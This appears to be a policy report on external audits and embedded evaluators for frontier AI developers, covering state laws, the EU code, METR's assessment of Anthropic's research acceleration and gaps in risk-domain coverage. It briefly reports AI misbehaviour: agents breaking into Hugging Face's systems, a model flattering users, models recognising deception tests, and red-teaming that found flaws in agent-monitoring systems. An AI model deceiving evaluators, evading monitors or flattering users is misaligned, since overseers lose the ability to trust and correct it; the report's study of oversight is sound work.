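The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, was the first in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor must check each year whether a company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, including the rule that it follow its own framework. The auditor must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and explain the audit's method and any conflicts of interest.

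The auditor can see unredacted versions of the company's published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The company may restrict copying or require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, a rule that is clearer than the EU's definition of independence and would stop OpenAI from hiring Microsoft as its auditor.

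If a company promised in its framework to have outsiders run a biology test on every major model and then skipped the test for one, the auditor should report the deviation. The public often cannot detect this because the relevant records are private. But the law does not require the auditor to test a model, so a company could pass its audit without any outsider having measured what the model can do.

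### How an audit inherits the framework's gaps

An auditor who checks compliance with a framework judges the company only against what the framework contains. An auditor could find that OpenAI had followed every rule in its Preparedness Framework without learning anything about persuasion, which the framework no longer tracks. Vague commitments also limit what an audit can find. If a company promises outside tests only where it considers them feasible, an auditor may find no deviation when the company decides that a test of AI research automation isn't feasible.

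The Illinois law limits this problem by naming catastrophic risks. A framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for them, so an auditor could object to a framework that ignored loss of control. But the law does not specify the thresholds, so an auditor has little basis for objecting to one that a company has set too high. California's abandoned proposal, as the committee described it, focused the audit on companies' own protocols, so the audit would have depended even more on what companies chose to write.

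The rules on changes to frameworks have a similar limit. All three states require a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU code requires a log of what changed and why. These rules make it harder for a company to drop a risk without public notice, but it can still drop one the law doesn't name if it gives a reason.

### The objections

Some critics say the Illinois law harms innovation and "picks winners" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, raises a more specific concern, that the law is part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. Overlapping paperwork would cost companies money without producing more tests. So far the overlap is modest, because New York rewrote its law to match California's and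 Illinois copied much of both. Illinois would also accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, if one existed. The revenue threshold spares small companies, though a yearly audit would be a bigger burden for a company just above $500 million than for Google.

The EU code reduces companies' work by concentrating effort on the riskiest models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it has little extra work to do on them. This is sensible for weapons skills, because a smaller model usually knows less, but riskier for behaviour, because a smaller model can behave worse, as GPT-6 Sol did in OpenAI's message-board test. A company that knows of such a difference should not treat the smaller model as similarly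 safe for loss of control without further work.

A shortage of evaluators is a more serious difficulty. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. Auditors would need experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier safety. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred specialists work in the field, and audits and outside tests would compete for them.

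A rough calculation suggests that the EU's demands, at least, can be met. The code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its systemic risk obligations. If ten companies each released three models a year that needed outside tests for all four risks, and each test took five people 20 business days, the work would occupy about 55 people full time. This excludes time to design new tests, which may be considerable. The mix of skills is a bigger problem than the number of people, since many evaluators work on cyber or biology and few on manipulation.

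Illinois's delay until 2028 gives firms some time to train staff, and a legal duty gives them a reason to. The EU's exception for failed searches prevents a shortage of qualified evaluators from blocking every release, but it weakens the incentive to fix the shortage, because a company can search, find nobody and proceed. A company that offers three days of access and little money may find nobody even when qualified evaluators exist, so the AI Office could counter this by asking companies what terms they offered.

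Lists written into law also become outdated. A list from 2020 might have omitted loss of control, and one from 2026 may omit a risk that seems obvious in 2030. Companies can revise their frameworks much faster than legislatures can amend statutes. California requires yearly advice on updating its definitions of frontier models and developers, but not on updating its list of catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois will publish regular reports that may recommend changes to their laws, starting in 2028 and 2029.

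The EU code is more flexible because companies must look for risks beyond the named four. Its drafters also urged the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Slow revision also has an advantage, because no company can remove harmful manipulation from the EU's list by updating its own framework.

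## Evaluators placed inside companies since September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator that works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Most outside testers see a model for days or weeks around its release. An evaluator inside the company can also follow the model's training, read internal data and ask staff how they use the model. Several AI companies endorsed the idea in September 2026, and in November METR published two detailed documents based on internal access to Anthropic.

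Some outsiders had worked on companies' internal systems before September 2026. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That was a short project on one question, whereas the September commitments were supposed to make inside access regular.

### What the companies promised

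In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down. Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly supported embedding outside organisations.

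Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under the broadest reading of that pledge, a company could hire one evaluator for one risk, or commission an audit of paperwork instead of a test.

The promises followed the summer's security incidents, after which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety. The companies therefore had both practical and reputational reasons to want outside scrutiny. The arrangements at these two companies have been reported in the most detail so far.

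### What OpenAI wants outsiders to assess

OpenAI published its priorities on 22 September in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document contains four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work.

The definitions of "safety claim" and "safety case" determine much of the scope. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested against evidence, and it should specify the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. The company must also state the argument's assumptions and uncertainties, and any remaining risk.

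One of the four areas is independent assessment of these safety cases, for training, evaluation, internal use and release. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether OpenAI's teams kept to the conditions in the safety case. They would also examine whether training rewards deception, cheating on tasks or getting around restrictions. This would cover much earlier stages of development than OpenAI's previous outside tests. The outside tests of GPT-5 all finished after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff.

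OpenAI also wants assessors with grey-box access to test whether a model's safeguards withstand jailbreaks and prevent it from giving significant help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It wants authorised tests, under realistic conditions, of how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

OpenAI writes that access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed". But an assessor who starts with a safety case is starting with risks the company has already written down. If OpenAI makes no claim about persuasion, an assessor can check every claim without examining persuasion at all. The assessor would need permission to ask for a missing safety case, and time to investigate without one.

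OpenAI expects several assessors to take different parts of the work according to their expertise. This is sensible, but whoever divides the work largely decides which risks get an assessor. In November OpenAI assigned four outside organisations to its first phase of embedded assessments, which covered alignment, safeguards and monitoring but did not include a separate assessment of AI research automation.

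Under the principles, companies get time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, and they can request redactions. A right to request redactions is weaker than the right of written approval in the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025. How much assessors gain in practice depends on what happens when they refuse a request.

One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour by its own agents. METR reported on 22 October that the two had found several new vulnerabilities. These flaws were in the company's monitoring, so a pre-release test of a model would not have found them.

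### Who works with Anthropic

Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face would be an unusual choice because OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. That incident gives it a strong motive to look for problems, though it has less experience than METR in measuring risk.

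METR has the deepest access that Anthropic has announced. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, adds that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that they have company hardware and a place to work.

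**Accenture** will work through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the tasks as evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing alignment and testing safeguards. Apart from assessing alignment, these tasks could apply to almost any risk, so the list doesn't show whether Faculty will examine cyberattacks, chemical weapons or political manipulation.

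**SecureBio** specializes in biological risk, and its new work is likely to be in the same field. According to a web page titled *SecureBio*, it helped develop tests for Claude Mythos Preview that covered long virology tasks, questions combining text and images, and whether a model could design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Because it supplied these tests for Anthropic's own threat assessment, SecureBio was less independent than an evaluator that reaches and publishes its own verdict.

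Anthropic chose all three organisations. It says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and must be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they assess. These are sound criteria for choosing an evaluator, but they do not determine which risks need outside evaluation.

The funding also complicates evaluators' independence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year from each company, more than twice UK AISI's annual budget. This money could ease the shortage of evaluators. But Accenture's ordinary business is helping companies and governments deploy AI, so it benefits commercially when AI products succeed and may have reason to avoid offending their makers. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and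 no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

METR, by contrast, took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. However, METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for engineering and research as well as evaluations. An evaluator could pay for its own tokens, but it would still depend on the company for access.

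### How METR measured the pace of Anthropic's research

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. By comparison, UK AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 for sabotage. About nine of METR's eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced employee-like access on 15 October, so the assessment only partly tested that arrangement.

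The evaluators held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive direct access to unreleased models. It studied the company's records of them, which suited a question about the speed of progress over two and a half years.

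The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models tested at different times. METR estimated how quickly scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 and how quickly they rose afterward, then divided the second rate by the first. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access. An outsider relying on public launches would have had to leave out these models, which provide some of the newest evidence.

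| METR's analysis | Rate of improvement compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of models and the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are moved the estimate more. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Progress at Anthropic had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it was.

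METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers' models were included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would mean that part of the measured speed-up never happened.

METR's overall judgement therefore rested on more than the index, and not everyone on its team agreed with it. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this qualification when it summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

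### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A company can speed up by hiring people or buying more computers, so METR also had to estimate AI's contribution. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. For late 2025, it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, an estimate it called substantially uncertain.

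If progress has doubled and, as METR guesses, AI supplied about four-fifths of the increase, then without AI the company would have been moving at roughly 1.2 times its earlier pace. This assumes that the effects of each cause simply add up, which they may not, since more researchers can also make more use of AI.

The people METR interviewed gave different accounts. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

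METR was right to give the polls little weight. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish, and may use the saved time for experiments that fail. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey to argue that AI was not close to automating research. In the new assessment, it was equally cautious about answers that suggested rapid acceleration.

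### The disagreement over a factor of two

On the same day, METR published its review of the automated research section in Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic had concluded that the models available on 15 July had not crossed the early warning threshold, but METR found it plausible that they already had.

The public version of the Risk Report said AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR could also read, gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought readers would have learned more if Anthropic had described the speed-up as about two.

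In Anthropic's partial defence, its central estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of 2, and the company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold, and a company almost at a threshold should prepare differently from one well below it. Only an evaluator with both versions could have found the problem. The earlier review of the misalignment section also used the internal Risk Report, but Jurkovic and colleagues had no other internal data to compare it with.

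Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The company had moved towards METR's position within five days, although nothing in the filing shows that the review was the reason.

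The review also appeared late, nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed. At twice the old pace, four months bring as much progress as eight months used to. Embedded evaluators could in principle report much sooner, because they don't have to wait for the company to finish and send them a document.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both publications, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

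These terms improve on those for the October review of the misalignment section, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Under them, METR can reach and announce a conclusion, but Anthropic controls most of what others would need to check it.

Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR reported this reason without endorsing it. The reason is stronger here than it would be in most domains, because evidence of what makes AI research faster may show competitors how to speed up too, which would increase the risk METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell which ones served which purpose.

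METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the redaction matter more, because another competent evaluator might have read the same material and settled on 1.4 or 2.5. METR acknowledges that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

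A second evaluator with the same access could reduce this problem without making the evidence public. A government institute could also do this, since UK AISI and CAISI already protect sensitive material. No second organisation is reported to have examined the evidence behind METR's estimate.

Information security is a good reason to have an outside evaluator's staff work on company hardware, because a small non-profit that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later attackers searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information.

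### What outsiders ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum, the coalition behind the AEF-1 standard, published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR and SecureBio who signed in a personal capacity. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions. Some signatories lead organisations that companies might hire, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the conditions would restrict evaluators as well as companies.

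The condition that most affects which risks are tested is that companies should embed several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas", each with relevant technical expertise. Companies should also let evaluators reveal where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This would prevent a company from treating one evaluator as sufficient for every risk. However, the signatories do not specify who decides which areas are priorities, and a company could meet the condition by embedding three evaluators for risks it already tracks.

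Another condition is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company. This could exclude a consulting firm that also helps customers use the company's models, so Accenture would need to show that its evaluation work is separate or that its other business with Anthropic is small. The signatories also want evaluators to be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding when they reach unflattering conclusions.

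METR's assessment met some of the conditions better than others. METR had editorial control of its conclusions and disclosed what access it had, that it was not paid and that there were redactions. But the signatories want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, whereas Anthropic could turn down individual requests. They also want the redaction process to have a time limit and to be used only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's stated reason could fit within that list, so even these conditions could let a company withhold a lot of evidence.

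Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, has a more basic criticism of the plans to check companies' claims. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify, and that no company has published a set that covers all the important questions. She therefore thinks evaluators should produce new evidence by forming hypotheses about risk and finding creative ways to test them.

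This would change the scope of outside work more than a review of safety cases would. For example, an investigator might ask whether agents behave differently when the monitoring system fails, even if the company had never made a claim about it. The advantage of OpenAI's approach is that a specific written claim gives an evaluator something to disprove and makes it harder for the company to change its argument later. Evaluators can do both if they keep some of their time for questions the company has not asked.

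Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Other companies could then learn which safety practices work, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were competent and whether they were too friendly to the company. Redactions left METR's Anthropic assessment, published six weeks later, well short of this. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its title, and METR's assessment supports it, since readers saw little of the extensive material the evaluators saw.

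More access will not make up for weak methods either. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 illustrates this, because METR had nearly three months with internal data and still could not settle which statistical assumptions were right.

### Who chooses the domains, and which have no embedded evaluator

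Evaluators placed inside a company gain more control over the questions they ask than over the risk domains they examine. At Anthropic, METR could decide how to measure acceleration, compare public statements with private ones, and conclude that a threshold might already have been crossed. It would have had much less freedom to do this if it had only had a model to test. But METR's earlier agreement for testing the Mythos models covered only AI research, and its autumn assessment covered the same subject. Anthropic chose to invite METR, which was known for this work, just as it chose to invite a biology specialist.

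An evaluator with broad access might still notice a danger that nobody asked it to look for. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to "identify blind spots", but to do that they must be free to investigate and publish what they notice outside their assigned subject. A METR researcher who came across troubling evidence about users' mental health might have neither the expertise nor the permission to pursue it.

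The table shows what the announcements suggest about coverage by evaluators working with the two companies under the new arrangements.

| Risk domain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI research automation | METR | None reported |
| Misalignment | Accenture, planned | First phase of embedded assessments |
| Biology | SecureBio, judging by its speciality | Through tests of safeguards |
| Cyber | None named | Through tests of safeguards |
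| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None reported | None reported |
| Manipulation of the public | None reported | None reported |
| Discrimination and psychological harm | None reported | None reported |

The entries for SecureBio and Accenture are the least certain because neither has published results from this work. The phrase "through tests of safeguards" may suggest broader testing than it means, because such tests do not measure what the model itself can do.

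The most obvious gap in OpenAI's outside assessments is AI research automation. OpenAI plans to have outsiders assess its safety cases for training and internal use, which could fill this gap if one of those cases covers models that speed up its own research. The Anthropic assessment shows that outsiders can study the subject from records and interviews, without rerunning a company's secret tests, so secrecy alone is no longer a convincing reason to have no outside assessment.

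Classified knowledge may explain the gap on nuclear weapons, but no similar obstacle explains why no one is working on manipulation, discrimination or emotional dependence. The open letter's signatories, who include people who study algorithmic bias and the psychological effects of AI, want embedded evaluators to investigate significant incidents of real-world harm. The letter also links to a mental health evaluation by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, as an early use of the AEF-1 standard.

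Inside access could also help a great deal with these subjects. An evaluator at OpenAI in April 2025 could have seen that expert testers had doubts about the flattering update to GPT-4o, and that the company had no release test for flattery. To study how dependence develops, an evaluator would also need data from real conversations. The letter's exception for customers' sensitive data would limit access to that data, so the evaluator might have to work with anonymised samples or with users who had agreed to take part.

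## What the cases share, and what "externally evaluated" can mean

No risk domain has regular outside tests at every developer, and even the companies with the most outside testing have gaps. The table covers models released in 2025 and 2026. "Regular" means public documents report an outside test for most of a developer's main models, and "occasional" means they report one for one or a few models. Capability, disposition and safeguard tests all count if the developer cooperated.

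| Risk domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Regular | Occasional | Regular | Occasional | None reported | None reported |
| Cyber | Regular | Occasional, then paused | Regular | Occasional | Occasional | Unclear for Z.ai; otherwise none reported |
| Misalignment | Regular | Regular up to Claude Opus 4.7 | Regular | Occasional | None reported | Unclear for Z.ai; otherwise none reported |
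| AI research automation | Regular in 2025, occasional in 2026 | Regular since June 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Manipulation of the public | None reported | None reported | Regular | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Discrimination and psychological harm | Occasional | None reported | Unclear | None reported | None reported | None reported |

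Google's entries are based largely on work by testers it did not name. The table leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons because governments may classify such work, so an empty cell would be little evidence that none had been done.

Outsiders can also test a released model without the developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without company involvement. It also lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

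Of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, only Google has regular outside tests for manipulation. Anthropic has them for AI research automation, but Google doesn't. A company that leaves out either domain therefore can't easily argue that nobody knows how to test it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic did run its own manipulation tests on Claude Opus 4.7, using two invented influence campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to polarise a country. The institute found no mention of manipulation tests for GPT-5.5.

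Outside testing has not spread steadily to more companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), five of eight companies reported some outside testing of their main model, and three of those five named a tester. In the 2026 edition, four of nine companies reported any, but all four named testers.

### Why some domains have more tests than others

Severity best explains which domains come first. An engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack could do enormous damage in one event, and the companies, the government institutes and the EU's code all give these risks priority. Severity also helps explain why outsiders so rarely test for emotional dependence. But it cannot explain the gaps in outside testing for AI research automation. OpenAI and Google both consider this risk severe enough to track, yet Google reports no outside test of it, and OpenAI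 reports none for two of its 2026 models, including its most capable model with a published card.

The supply of evaluators also explains part of this pattern. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them. The developers had done 68% themselves, and the same few outside evaluators appeared in several companies' cards. Much of the funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Because so few organisations do this work, their specialities largely determine what outsiders test.

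A shortage of staff at METR might even explain the missing test of AI research automation for GPT-6 Astra. METR was working inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, and OpenAI released Astra in September. But METR also published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that month, and nobody has said whether OpenAI asked METR to evaluate Astra. The two organisations had not fallen out. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR was among the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November.

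A shortage of outside evaluators is a poor explanation for the nearly empty columns. Meta engaged several firms for Muse Spark that already worked for its competitors, and xAI or Mistral could presumably have approached them too. A shortage also doesn't explain the lack of independent tests for psychological harm, since OpenAI has recruited many mental health experts as advisers.

Government priorities explain what the public institutes test, including the British emphasis on loss of control and the absence of work on bias. The effect of these priorities on companies is less clear. Google and OpenAI both signed the EU code, which names manipulation as a risk, but only Google reports outside tests for it.

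Developers' own interests are most useful for explaining differences between companies that face the same risk. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. Concern for secrecy is consistent with OpenAI's reliance on internal tests of AI research and may be one reason Google withheld testers' names.

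Companies commission more biology and cyber tests than almost any other kind, even though these are the most likely to oblige them to add expensive safeguards. Anthropic also invited METR to examine its research, knowing that METR might disagree with it about a warning threshold, and METR did disagree. A more cynical account, in which companies avoid any test that might embarrass them, fits this evidence less well.

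Outside testing varies between risk domains mostly because of how severe the risks are and how many evaluators are able to test them. Differences between companies come mostly from the developers' own choices. There is not enough evidence to tell whether secrecy, cost or reputation drives those choices, because companies seldom explain why a risk was not tested externally. Anthropic is a rare exception, having explained its pause in outside cyber tests.

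### Some domain or every domain

A company can truthfully call a model "externally evaluated" if one outsider tested it for one risk. A customer or legislator may take the phrase to mean that outsiders tested every risk that matters. Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 all meet the weaker standard. However, the public record shows outside tests in several domains for GPT-5 and in only one each for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

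The stronger meaning depends on who decides which domains are relevant. Outsiders tested GPT-5.5 in two of the three categories that OpenAI tracks and three of the six rows in the table above. They also covered three of the four domains in the EU code, if biology tests are enough to cover all weapons of mass destruction. All three figures describe the same tests, so a claim about coverage is hard to interpret without the list of domains it uses.

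An evaluator's right to publish matters too. Charnock and colleagues discuss contracts with an exit clause, which lets a developer keep adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. Under such a clause, a developer can call a model "externally evaluated" even if the results were bad. Developers can agree to other terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval.

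### What three clean tests are worth

An invented example shows how much the choice of domains can matter. Suppose a model has eight relevant risk domains, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. An outside test catches a flaw 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Outsiders test three domains and find nothing wrong.

Before any tests, the chance that all eight domains are sound is 0.9⁸, or 0.430, which leaves a 57% chance of at least one flaw. To update that figure, start with a single tested domain. There are two ways to get a clean result:

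- The domain is sound, which has a probability of 0.90.
- The domain has a flaw and the test misses it, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03.

A clean result therefore has probability 0.93, and the domain is sound in 0.90 ÷ 0.93 = 0.9677 of those cases. The chance that all three tested domains are sound is 0.9677³, or 0.9063. For the five untested domains it is still 0.9⁵, or 0.5905. Multiplying the two gives 0.5352, so the chance of at least one flaw is now 0.4648, or about 46%.

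The same method gives the other rows of the next table. In the last two rows, the chance of a flaw still averages 10% but varies by domain.

| Domains with a clean outside test | Chance of at least one flaw before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Three of eight equally risky domains | 57% | 46% |
| All eight equally risky domains | 57% | 23% |
| The three safest (2% each; the other five 14.8%) | 58% | 56% |
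| The three riskiest (20% each; the other five 4%) | 58% | 34% |

Three clean tests of the safest domains remove almost none of the original risk, while three clean tests of the riskiest remove about two-fifths of it. A press release could describe both in the same words. A developer usually has internal results before it invites outside evaluators, so it has some idea which domains are riskier. The record doesn't suggest that companies systematically choose the safest domains, given how often they choose biology and cyber, but a reader who knows only the number of tests can't rule that out.

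Better tests of the same three domains would not help much. If all eight domains are equally risky, even perfect tests of those three would leave a 41% chance of a flaw in the five that nobody examined. Ordinary tests of all eight would lower the chance of a remaining flaw to 23%.

The weakest part of the example is its assumption that flaws are independent. A careless company may be careless everywhere, in which case a clean result in one domain also suggests that the others are safer. If a model had either all eight flaws or none, three clean tests would cut the risk from 10% to 0.3%. Real flaws probably fall somewhere between independence and this extreme. GPT-4o is a reason not to assume too strong a connection, since Apollo's result on scheming was reassuring, but a later update still made the model flatter users.

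Errors in the tests may also be related. A model that recognises one test for deception and behaves well may recognise the next, so a second clean result would add less evidence than the calculation implies. The example also treats all flaws as equally bad. A company that tests first for the flaws that could kill the most people may greatly reduce the expected harm, even if the chance that the model has at least one flaw hardly changes.

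### How far an evaluation reaches

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes a way to describe the depth of outside scrutiny. It starts from the field in late 2025, when outside evaluators concentrated on models and paid much less attention to controls across a company's platform or to how the company made safety decisions. Most assessments covered a single point in time, and companies often changed their systems afterwards without giving evaluators a chance to reassess them.

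In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) similarly described outside assurance as largely confined to narrow technical domains, with little evidence that it covered companies' governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. METR's later work inside companies has begun to change this, but only for a few subjects.

Brundage and colleagues compare both laws and company policies with their four categories of risk. They judge that the EU code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers emergent social phenomena, which the California and New York laws omit. Their list deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, and it has no separate category for AI research automation.

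The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Typical work | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
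| 2: moderate | Several months, with partial access to the model's internals, company records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years, with full access and authority to examine any area of concern | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks designed to detect deliberate deception | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

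*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It lists METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment among the first level 1 audits, and describes level 4 as infeasible with the technology of January 2026. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic had some features of level 2, including the use of internal data and staff interviews, but covered only AI research.

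The lower levels specify how thorough an evaluation is, but not which risks it covers. The paper's sample conclusion for level 1 concerns only cyberattacks, so a company could obtain that level of assurance without any outsider examining biological risks. Readers therefore need to know which risks were evaluated as well as the level. This matters less at level 3, because all of a company's activities are presumed to be in scope.

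Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might examine a company's best-behaved model and miss a riskier one, which is a reason not to apply results for GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Sol. A later change can also make a sound result obsolete, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

Several contributors to the paper work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit if companies bought more audits. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing the paper recommends. It matters less for the paper's warning about scope, because readers can check that against companies' own system cards.

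### What reporting standards would reveal

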